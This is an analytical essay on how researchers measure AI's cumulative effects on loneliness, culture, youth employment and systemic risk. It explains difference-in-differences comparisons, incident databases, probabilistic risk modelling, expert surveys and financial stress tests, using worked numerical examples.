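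Other products have had different effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app for students, found very small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. Adding up AI's effects on loneliness therefore makes little sense without knowing which products people use and what they would otherwise be doing.

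### Following people and culture for longer

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer than these trials did. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. The heaviest users at the start tended to remain heavy users. Those still using it heavily a year later reported less time with others in person and lower well-being.

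Early chatbot use was linked, through later use, to lower well-being, but the link was very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time, so it cannot show which changed first. Some people might turn to a chatbot because they have lost touch with friends and become unhappy. The study also lost nearly two thirds of its participants, who may have fared differently from the rest.

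Cultural change is even harder to track, because a shift in what a society reads and writes may not be visible in any one person or text. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that a few powerful models could make knowledge and culture more uniform, since their training data may favour dominant languages and perspectives.

A study that assesses texts one at a time could miss this completely. If 100 students write about a question on which there are 20 good arguments, each student might find four without AI, and the class as a whole might find 18. With AI, each essay might improve by including five arguments, but if they all came from the same six, the class would find 12 fewer than before.

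To look for such narrowing in real life, researchers could measure whether texts on the same subject grew more alike after chatbots became popular. They wouldn't need to work out how much of the later text AI wrote, which is difficult because people edit its drafts and pick up its phrases. But a rise in similarity could have other causes, such as search engines that send everybody to the same few pages.

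In July 2026, the UN panel concluded that the path from individual conversations to effects on society remains poorly understood. It found that existing evidence captures snapshots "but not the cumulative trajectory". The persuasion trial and the Character.AI study, which appeared later that year, do follow people over time, but neither measures effects on society.

### Why individual effects do not simply add up

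Multiplying a short-term result by the number of months gives a good estimate of the cumulative effect only if each month's effect lasts. In the next table, AI use adds one unit of some effect, such as lost skill, every month. The rows differ in how much of the existing effect carries over to the following month.

| Carried over each month | After two months | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
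| 40% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 12.0 | 60.0 |
| 105% | 2.1 | 15.9 | 354 |

The first row is close to the laboratory result on persuasion, in which about 40% of the effect remained after a month. The last row describes an effect that reinforces itself, as when someone who has lost some skill relies on AI more and so loses skill faster. No real effect could keep growing like that, because a person has only so much skill to lose. The bottom three rows are almost identical after two months but very different after five years. Most trials in this field last two months or less, so their results could easily look the same for a minor problem and a serious one.

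Multiplying the effect on each user by the number of users can also give the wrong total, because people influence one another. A voter persuaded by a chatbot may persuade friends, or the friends may talk the voter out of it. When someone asks AI for a recipe instead of phoning a parent, the parent loses a conversation too, even if they have never used AI. An experiment that measures only users would leave out the effect on the parent.

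Comparison groups also become less useful as AI spreads, because AI affects even people who don't use it. Participants who promise to stop using AI may also break that promise. Of those who completed the two-week break, 19% had used AI at some point during it. Such lapses usually make an effect look smaller than it is. Zhao and colleagues add that experiments introducing AI to new users will become harder to run as fewer non-users remain.

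Schools, employers and AI companies also respond to harms they notice. A school that sees exam results fall can change how it sets homework, and the protective tutor in Türkiye shows that changing a product's instructions can remove most of a harm. Such responses are less likely when the harm is hard to see or when users enjoy what causes it, as the ratings of Claude's conversations suggest they sometimes do.

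### A study that could measure the total

To capture effects that pass between people, researchers could randomise whole groups, such as offices, and vary how many people in each group get the AI. Suppose an employer with 90 offices wants to introduce a new AI assistant. Researchers choose 30 offices at random in which everybody gets it and 30 in which half the staff do, and the remaining 30 have to wait. They then count how many conversations each person has with colleagues in a week. The results might look like this:

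| Who gets the assistant | Conversations per person with the assistant | Conversations per person without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20 |
| Half the staff | 15 | 17 |
| Everybody | 12 | – |

In the offices where half the staff have the assistant, users have two fewer conversations a week than non-users, and an ordinary trial would measure that difference. But when everybody has the assistant, each person has eight fewer conversations a week than when nobody does. The ordinary trial finds only a quarter of the loss because non-users also have fewer conversations, as fewer colleagues come to them with questions.

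To find out whether the loss grows, researchers would have to keep measuring for several years. The waiting offices could get the assistant in random order, to keep a comparison group for as long as possible. Every six months, everyone could take a skills test without AI, and researchers could check whether each office's ideas were becoming more alike. They would need to record which version of the assistant people used, because companies replace their models often. They should also record any new training or rules that managers introduce, since these responses are part of the total effect. Once a year, some offices could switch the assistant off for a month to see how quickly skills and contact recovered.

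Such a study would be slow and expensive. Staff waiting for access would probably use other AI tools, so the study would measure only the effect of adding one more assistant. It would also miss effects that spread beyond the offices, such as a change in national politics. To measure those, researchers would have to compare regions or countries that adopted AI at different times, and they could not randomly choose which went first.

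## Is AI changing employment? A test of how well cumulative effects can be measured

If researchers can track any cumulative effect of AI, they should be able to track its effect on employment, because governments and payroll companies have counted jobs every month for decades. Few countries regularly measure loneliness or how alike students' essays are, so it is harder to compare early and late adopters of AI on those outcomes. Employment also matters to the theory of gradual disempowerment, which begins with institutions no longer needing people's work.

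Forecasts differ widely. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) contrasts two from 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report by the consultancy McKinsey, falls somewhere in between. It estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in ten years than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation.

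Part of the disagreement is about what employers do when each worker gets more done. Suppose a firm's ten accountants each prepare 100 tax returns a year, and AI raises that to 125. The firm then needs only eight accountants if clients still want 1,000 returns, but twelve if lower prices attract enough clients to bring the total to 1,500. AI can also create work, such as checking what a chatbot has written. Economists can't tell from theory alone whether the job losses or the gains will be larger, so they have to look at what happened.

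### Scoring a job's exposure to AI

Researchers often don't know who uses AI at work, so many start from what AI could do. They take a US government list of the tasks in each occupation and rate whether a language model could speed up each one. In the scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, a task counts in full if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would require extra software built on the model. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four that count in full and four that count half, would have an exposure score of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Researchers then rank the occupations and usually divide them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

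A high score means that AI could speed up much of the work, not that anyone uses AI for it or that employers will need fewer people. Anthropic's Economic Index partly fills this gap by counting conversations with Claude about each task and recording whether users hand the task over or work on it with the chatbot, but it covers only one company's users.

The choice of score may matter less than one would expect, since the think tank EIG (2025) got similar results with five different measures. But the choice of occupations to group together can matter a great deal. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald, while total employment grew by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries, whose numbers are rising because health care is growing,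 the fall was 1.6%.

### Comparing changes in two groups

A fall in exposed jobs proves little by itself, because jobs may be disappearing everywhere. Economists therefore often use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. Here are some figures for an invented city:

| Type of job | Before AI | Three years later | Change |
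|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |
| Less exposed | 500 | 550 | +10% |

The two changes differ by 15 percentage points. If exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, the city would now have 1,100 of them, so the estimated shortfall is 150 jobs, or about 14% of that total.

This estimate is right only if both types of job would have grown at the same rate without AI. If exposed jobs would have grown by only 4% without AI, the true shortfall is 90. Researchers usually check whether employment in the two groups changed at similar rates in earlier years. If it did, the assumption is more believable, but this doesn't prove it.

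The method also works only if AI does not affect the comparison group, and in a labour market it may. Suppose that neither number would have changed without AI, but that AI led employers to turn away 50 people from exposed jobs, and those people then found less exposed ones. This would produce exactly the figures in the table. The method would still give a shortfall of 150 jobs, although the city would have the same number of jobs as before.

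### Young workers in American payroll records

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. The exposed occupations therefore have 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown as fast as the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave a shortfall of 15%.

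Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed group, so these records contain no sign of general job losses. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so looking only at the total would miss what happened to them.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more young people left or lost their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from experience, and textbook knowledge is much of what a new graduate has to offer. Basic pay followed much the same trend in exposed and less exposed jobs, although the records leave out bonuses and shares.

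The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Differences in education could explain part of it. In the least exposed group, no occupation has more than 35% graduates, so comparing more and less exposed jobs partly means comparing graduate and non-graduate work. When the researchers adjusted for this, the difference between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is a better estimate of AI's effect if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

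The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2.2 in the government's large American Community Survey. The survey figure is uncertain enough that the true gap could be zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average American firm, so some of the young people missing from its records may be working at small companies.

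### Chatbot users in Danish national records

Unlike the American researchers, Humlum and Vestergaard had data on who actually used AI. Late in 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, journalism and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly national records of each person's pay and hours.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than people who had neither used a chatbot nor been encouraged to, but the gap was about as large before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how each group's pay changed and found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero. They could rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day.

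This comparison leaves out graduates whom nobody had hired, because the survey went only to people who already worked in the 11 occupations in 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not, and found no difference in how their total employment or their hiring of young people had changed.

Work did change in other ways. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools said AI had given them entirely new tasks, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job, which helps explain why their recorded hours stayed the same.

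### How both studies could be right

| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Millions of workers at American firms that use ADP | 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations, and their workplaces |
| Records end | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main outcome | Number of workers aged 22 to 25 | Earnings and hours, plus employment at each workplace |
| Comparison group | Workers of the same age in less exposed occupations | Similar workers and workplaces that had not adopted chatbots |
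| Result | 19% shortfall | Close to zero |

The Danish records end eighteen months earlier, but this explains only part of the difference, since the gap in the ADP records was already large in 2024. The choice of comparison group matters more. Suppose the number of young people in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 89, both at firms that use chatbots and at firms that do not, while the number in less exposed jobs rises from 100 to 110. The American method compares the two kinds of job and gives a shortfall of 19%, while the Danish method gives zero because exposed jobs fell equally at both kinds of firm.

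Something like this seems to have happened in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same kind of decline among young workers in exposed occupations there, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. The two studies' findings about what happened therefore differ much less than their headline results suggest, but the cause of the decline remains unclear.

The simplest explanation is that something other than AI reduced hiring at all these firms. But AI could still be responsible if employers put off hiring trainees because they expect software to do the work soon, even if they don't use it yet. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that this would push their estimates towards zero. Their comparison is also imperfect because about 40% of workers whose employers neither encouraged nor supplied chatbots had used them for work anyway. They argue that firms adopting AI can affect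 other firms only if their own hiring or pay changes first, and neither had. This is a good argument about competition between firms, but it doesn't cover employers who hire less because of what they expect AI to do.

A third study, Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, found slower wage growth in the occupations that use Claude most and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found nearly the reverse. The new result does not contradict the payroll evidence either, because a fall in hiring that affects only people in their early twenties could easily fail to show up in averages for whole occupations.

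### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report's main finding, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued along its path from 2005 to 2019. The report concludes that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners.

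The ADP records and job advertisements both support the point about hiring. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings that were for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The figure of 1.5 million is less certain, because payroll records don't include people who were never hired. Researchers can only count them by estimating how many jobs there should have been.

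Small changes in that estimate make a large difference. Suppose a group of industries had 33 million jobs at the end of 2019 and has 34 million six years later:

| Growth expected each year | Jobs expected after six years | Jobs missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34.0 million | 0 |
| 1.0% | 35.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 1.5% | 36.1 million | 2.1 million |
| 2.0% | 37.2 million | 3.2 million |

Real estimates vary in the same way. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Burning Glass's chief economist, Gad Levanon, found that employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019, and was about 3 million below that trend by early 2026. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a shortfall of 2.3 million for the same industries at about the same time, based on hiring from 2010 to 2019. The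 November report covers fewer jobs, so its lower figure is not directly comparable. But a trend that begins in 2005 also includes the 2008–2009 recession, which probably makes it flatter.

It isn't obvious which trend is right. Employment grew quickly in the 2010s partly because unemployment was falling from a very high level, which could not continue indefinitely. Economists have mistakenly projected such growth forward before. After the pandemic, many said that America was more than five million jobs short of its earlier trend, and *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* argued that the number was inflated for this reason. The population is also ageing. Hiring Lab projects that at current immigration levels the US labour force will shrink by 3.7% by 2032, although it expects worker shortages to be less of a problem in white-collar industries.

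Even if the jobs are missing, AI may not be the main reason. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic, and several of their chief executives have admitted it. Quartz (2026) reports that the workers they later laid off had been there for about two years on average, which suggests that the companies were reversing their recent hiring. Levanon replies that the information industry accounts for less than a tenth of his 3 million missing jobs, and that overall white-collar employment had only just returned to its old trend by late 2022, which would mean there was little excess to reverse. His reply depends on the choice of trend, because the same employment figures would look like over-hiring against a flatter one.

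Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, since the US central bank began raising them in March 2022 and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap for young workers barely changed. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected office jobs.

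The timing counts against AI as the original cause. Employment in Levanon's industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and companies are unlikely to have reorganised around it by then, especially if new technology spreads slowly. The cause may have changed over time. Axios suggests that companies first cut back after over-hiring, then found ways to manage with fewer people, and only in 2025 and 2026 began to rely on AI or to expect that they soon could. If so, the share of missing jobs due to AI may differ from year to year.

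### A passing adjustment or a compounding loss?

Suppose a profession takes on 100 new people a year and each works for 40 years, so that it has 4,000 members. Then employers cut their intake to 80. The table shows how many people the profession is short of, depending on what they do next:

| Yearly intake | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to 100 after five years | 100 | 100 | 100 |
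| Stays at 80 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Falls by a further 5% each year | 138 | 358 | 974 |

After five years, the profession has lost between 2.5% and 3.5% of its members, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation. After twenty years, it has lost 2.5%, 10% or 24%, depending on the path. ChatGPT is four years old, so researchers can infer very little yet from total employment about which path the United States is on.

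The situation in the last row could arise if a profession with fewer experienced people trained fewer beginners. *The First Rung Problem*, a policy brief from March 2026, warns of a "missing cohort", in which companies that stop hiring juniors have too few mid-career staff ten years later. Companies might correct this themselves, since a shortage would raise the pay of experienced staff and give employers a reason to train people again. AI might also be doing the experienced workers' jobs by then, in which case there would be no shortage, but far more people would have lost work.

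The decline among young workers in exposed jobs already looks unlikely to be just a correction after the pandemic boom. These workers did unusually well early in the pandemic because much of their work could move online, so some later decline was to be expected. In the ADP records, their advantage over the least exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points, then returned to its starting level by November 2022. They then lost about another 17 points relative to that group, and the gap kept widening after interest rates had begun to fall.

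The next age group should provide better evidence. Someone who was 24 when ChatGPT came out was 27 or 28 by June 2026. If young people are only starting their careers later, employment of people in their late twenties in exposed occupations should catch up. If they have missed their chance, the gap should appear in older age groups as they age. So far the ADP records show a small gap for workers aged 26 to 30. Their employment grew about 6 percentage points less in the second most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, and about 5 points less in the most exposed group, though the 5-point difference could be due to chance. The gap might reflect the same people growing older, or AI might be starting to affect more experienced workers.

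To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow individuals, including those who never got a job exposed to AI. Payroll data can't track people whom the payroll company's clients never hired, but Denmark's national records could. Researchers could compare what people who left university in 2023 earn at 30 with what earlier graduates earned at that age. If the two groups earn about the same, the labour market has absorbed the change, even if many of the 2023 graduates work in fields they didn't plan to enter. Job titles would be less useful than earnings, because standard statistics are poor at capturing the jobs that new technologies create, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* explains.

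Extending the Danish comparison of workplaces to 2026 would help to identify the cause. If firms that adopted chatbots early now hire fewer beginners than similar firms that did not, AI becomes a much more likely explanation. If the early adopters hired fewer beginners while they reorganised but have since increased hiring again, other firms may well do the same. But if young people's prospects keep worsening at both kinds of firm, the measured difference between them will again be near zero, and researchers will need to ask employers why they stopped hiring.

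## Can a risk that has not yet occurred be estimated?

Neither a financial crash caused by AI agents nor a permanent loss of human control over institutions has happened, so there is nothing like the decades of monthly records that economists use to debate AI's effect on jobs. Researchers instead have to estimate these risks from records of smaller harms, models of how a disaster could unfold, expert opinion, or tests of how well a system would cope.

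### What gets into an incident database

Databases of AI incidents are the nearest thing to a historical record. The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did, and its editors decide which to include. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the same cases by type of risk and severity of harm, so a rise in both is only one piece of evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news stories. It covers incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where harm is plausible.

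*Bank of England Stress-Tests AI Risks to UK Financial Stability* (2026), an April entry in the OECD's monitor, describes the Bank's efforts to find out how AI could endanger British finance. According to its summary, no harm has occurred. A count of harms based on the monitor's entries would therefore include a regulator's attempt to prevent harm.

Incident counts also depend on how much harm people notice and report. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 harmful events one year and 800 the next, while the share that people report rises from 5% to 10%. An incident database would gain 50 entries in the first year and 80 in the second. Recorded incidents would rise by 60% even though harmful events fell by 20%.

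*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems raised at a workshop of 22 experts. Developers tend to publicise their successes but not their failures. Many records show that an incident happened but not which tools or abilities were involved, and it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed. Registers of software flaws, for example, typically omit AI's role even when other sources confirm it. Measuring AI's contribution will get harder as attackers use AI routinely, because researchers will have fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

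An incident database rarely includes slow and collective harms, because each report has to describe an event. In the hiring example, no employer saw anything unusual, and nothing happened on a particular day for a journalist to write about. If a medical profession lost 2% of its skill each year, there might be no incident until a patient died because a doctor could not work without AI. The database would then record the death but not the twenty years of decline before it.

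Incident records can prove that a type of failure is possible and help investigators understand it, but a lack of entries about cumulative harm is not evidence that the harm is absent.

### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the probability of a meltdown before enough had happened to calculate it from past cases. In its 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the probabilities. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to the failures that could cause it.

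The EU's code of practice asks AI developers to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are. Most proposals broadly follow the nuclear approach. An assessor defines a hazard, sets out the steps by which it could lead to harm, and estimates the probability of each step and the size of the damage.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often criminals using AI will bring down a country's payment system. The hazard is an AI model that is good at hacking. The criminals must get into the network, avoid detection and disable the payment software, and then the backup must fail. Experts estimate a 20% chance of success at each of the first three steps and a 25% chance that the backup fails. If the steps are independent, the chance that one attempt succeeds is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.2%. With ten attempts a year, the regulator should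 expect an outage about once every 50 years. If each outage costs €5 billion, the expected cost is €100 million a year.

Modest improvements in AI can greatly change this result. If a new model doubled the number of attempts and raised each of the criminals' three chances from 20% to 30%, outages would become nearly seven times as frequent.

Murray and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, researchers first estimate the risk without AI from historical data. Experts then use AI models' test scores to judge how much AI changes the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Each answer is a range, so a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to calculate a range for the final estimate.

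### When the steps share a cause

The calculation for the payment system assumes that success at one step does not change the probability of success at the next. That assumption is probably wrong, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

Suppose one attempt in ten uses a very capable model, which gives the criminals a 65% chance at each of their three steps. The other nine use weaker models, with a 15% chance at each. The average is still 20% per step, so the experts' figures were right. But the chance of getting through all three steps is 0.1 × 0.65³ + 0.9 × 0.15³, or about 3%, compared with 0.8% before. The capable model accounts for a tenth of all attempts, but about a third of those that get past the first step and two thirds of those that get past the second. The chance of success therefore rises from 20% at the first step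 to 31% at the second and 49% at the third.

The defences may also share a weakness. If the backup runs the same security software as the main system, an attack that defeats one will often defeat the other. In the last row of the table, the backup is assumed to fail against 75% of the attacks that get past the main system, although it would still fail against only 25% of all attacks.

| Assumption | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected outages, with ten attempts a year |
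|---|---|---|
| All steps are independent | 0.2% | One in 50 years |
| A few attackers have a much better model | 0.8% | One in 13 years |
| The backup also shares the main system's weakness | 2.3% | One in 4 years |

Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume their uncertain quantities are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". Correcting the assumption takes a lot of work, because five quantities form ten pairs that might be related and ten quantities form 45. They see this work as a good reason to keep models small.

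A Bayesian network is a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. It can represent a cause shared by several events, but an event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities. Standard networks also can't contain loops in which an effect feeds back into its own cause, which are central to the theory of gradual disempowerment.

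### Why nuclear methods do not transfer directly

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft can fail, but general-purpose AI works in settings its developers never foresaw, and its errors can be hard to spot. Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, unlike mechanical parts, so a risk model built around one line of attack may be out of date within months.

A model can include only the scenarios that somebody has thought of, so its estimate of the total risk will tend to be too low. The workshop's participants suggested that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. That is a serious weakness if a regulator wants to show that a system is safe enough.

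The results are also hard to check. Insurers can compare their flood models with records of floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Even a decade without a disaster would do little to show which estimates are right. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 2% a year and another at 0.2%, the probability of ten years without one is 82% on the first estimate and 98% on the second. After those ten years, someone who began with equal confidence in the two experts would still give the first a 45% chance of being right.

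Researchers can test parts of a risk model. In an "uplift study", people with little hacking experience attempt a challenge with or without an AI model, and researchers can compare the difference in results with the risk model's estimate for that step. They can also vary each number in the risk model to see which ones change the result most, then focus on those.

Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. They leave out job losses and discrimination, although they think some of the same questions may arise there. Numerical risk modelling is therefore most developed for the dangers that worry supporters of the capability view.

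### Pathways without probabilities

For slower risks, researchers have mostly described the steps without putting numbers on them. The pathway for gradual loss of control in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has three main parts:

- **Hazard:** AI systems with general capabilities
- **Event:** AI displaces human labour
- **Consequence:** people lose their autonomy

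In the more detailed version, capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Because most people want capable AI, governments can do little about the hazard itself and have to act later in the chain, for example by making sure people without work can still meet their needs.

The pathway covers only one scenario and gives no probabilities or estimates of severity. To quantify it, researchers would need to know how many jobs AI will eliminate, how many of the displaced workers will find new ones and how governments will respond. Economists still disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated in the past four years. Generous state benefits would break this chain, because people could still afford food and housing. But the scenario leaves out the possibility, described by Kulveit and colleagues, that people can lose their influence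 while living comfortably.

One historical comparison is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a single large sell order, followed by sales from high-speed trading programs, wiped almost $1 trillion off American shares. Prices recovered within half an hour. Traders had handed work over to algorithms gradually, over years, so the crash shows how slow change can lead to sudden failure. Because the market recovered so quickly, though, the crash is a poor guide to whether people could recover from a loss of control.

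### Systemic risk to the environment

AI's direct effects on the environment are easier to estimate than its effects through the rest of the economy. Google, for example, reported that its emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned with what happens when farms, oil companies and other industries build AI into their work. Their assessment for the German Informatics Society, part of a government-funded project, sorts the risks into three levels:

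| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structural conditions | The circumstances in which companies develop and use AI | A few powerful firms, weak regulation, pressure to make profits, secrecy |
| Amplification mechanisms | The ways in which AI spreads or increases damage | Rebound effects, dependence on choices that are hard to reverse |
| Manifested impacts | The damage that people can observe | Depleted resources, pollution, loss of local knowledge |

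A rebound effect occurs when making something more efficient leads people to use more of it. Suppose AI plans delivery routes so well that each delivery takes 20% less fuel. If lower prices then lead customers to order 40% more deliveries, total fuel use rises by 12% (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12). An auditor who tested only the route planner would report the saving per delivery and miss the rise in total fuel use.

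The levels also affect each other. Schön and colleagues argue that powerful companies can lobby against environmental rules, which further weakens regulation. Their example is the EU's AI Act, whose environmental provisions became weaker in the final negotiations.

The framework gives an auditor a useful list of things to look for, but its evidence is thin. Schön and colleagues did not review the literature systematically, and one person chose the sources. They interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies, and treat the interviews as illustrations. They also concentrate on harm, so the assessment cannot show whether AI does more damage to the environment than it prevents. Yet they want companies to weigh social benefits against environmental harm before releasing a model or deploying it widely. That requires estimating both, which they acknowledge is difficult because companies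 disclose little and the technology changes quickly.

### What expert agreement proves

When measurements are missing, researchers often ask experts. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to judge 27 measures that AI developers could take to reduce systemic risk. The 76 who replied had expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias.

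Three measures had the most support from the experts. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would work, 70–86% said the same of assessing a model's risks before release, and 62–87% of having outsiders audit the model before release. When asked to pick the ten best measures, almost two thirds of the experts included outside audits.

These figures do not show how likely any of the risks is, because the experts were not asked about likelihood. They also do not show how much a measure would help. Suppose all the experts think one measure would cut a risk by 5%, while half think another would cut it by 60% and the rest think it would do nothing. The first measure gets 100% agreement and the second only 50%, although the second has an average expected effect of 30%, six times as large.

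The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This made sense for comparing the measures, but real companies and regulators would probably achieve less. Only six of the 76 experts worked in industry, so the survey may have missed practical problems. Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite partly through professional networks, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

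Every expert surveyed rated all four risks, so a bioweapons specialist's opinion on discrimination counted as much as a discrimination specialist's. The experts had probably also read many of the same papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. The survey is still a reasonable guide to which measures deserve a trial. Some respondents doubted that audits alone could deal with complex, long-term or systemic risks.

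Participants in the workshop described in Jackson and colleagues' paper discussed who should supply probabilities. Few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some participants suggested generalists with a good forecasting record, but others doubted that generalists could judge highly technical questions. A cheaper option is to ask language models for estimates in place of experts. Their estimates can closely match those of human experts, but both could be wrong. Using several models also doesn't provide fully independent opinions, since the errors of three leading models on Metaculus questions were strongly correlated.

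Official forecasts can be even harder to check. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system, published its latest assessment of AI. Breeden (2026) summarised it for Parliament in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The committee said firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in a way that would pose systemic risk, but the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The warning is sensible but gives no date or probability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. The Bank's next two-yearly survey of financial firms' use of AI, planned for 2026, could at least show whether the adoption the committee expects is happening.

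### Testing how a system would cope

In a stress test, the regulator assumes that a disaster happens and finds out who could survive it. This avoids the hardest question, which is how likely the disaster is.

Regulators usually test firms one at a time, which can miss a systemic risk. Suppose ten banks would each need €9 billion in a crisis, and each plans to raise it by selling bonds worth €10 billion. If one bank sells, the price falls by 2% and it raises €9.8 billion, so it passes the test. If all ten sell at once, the price falls by 15% and each raises only €8.5 billion, which is less than it needs.

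British authorities spent much of 2026 working out how to include AI in financial stress tests. In January, a parliamentary committee called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to test how the financial sector would cope with shocks caused by AI (Gerace, 2026, *BOE, FCA must stress-test AI risks to financial system, lawmakers say*). By March, the Bank was planning to work through a scenario in which AI destroys large numbers of jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026). It was also considering adding the results to its stress tests of banks, since people who lose their jobs may stop repaying their loans.

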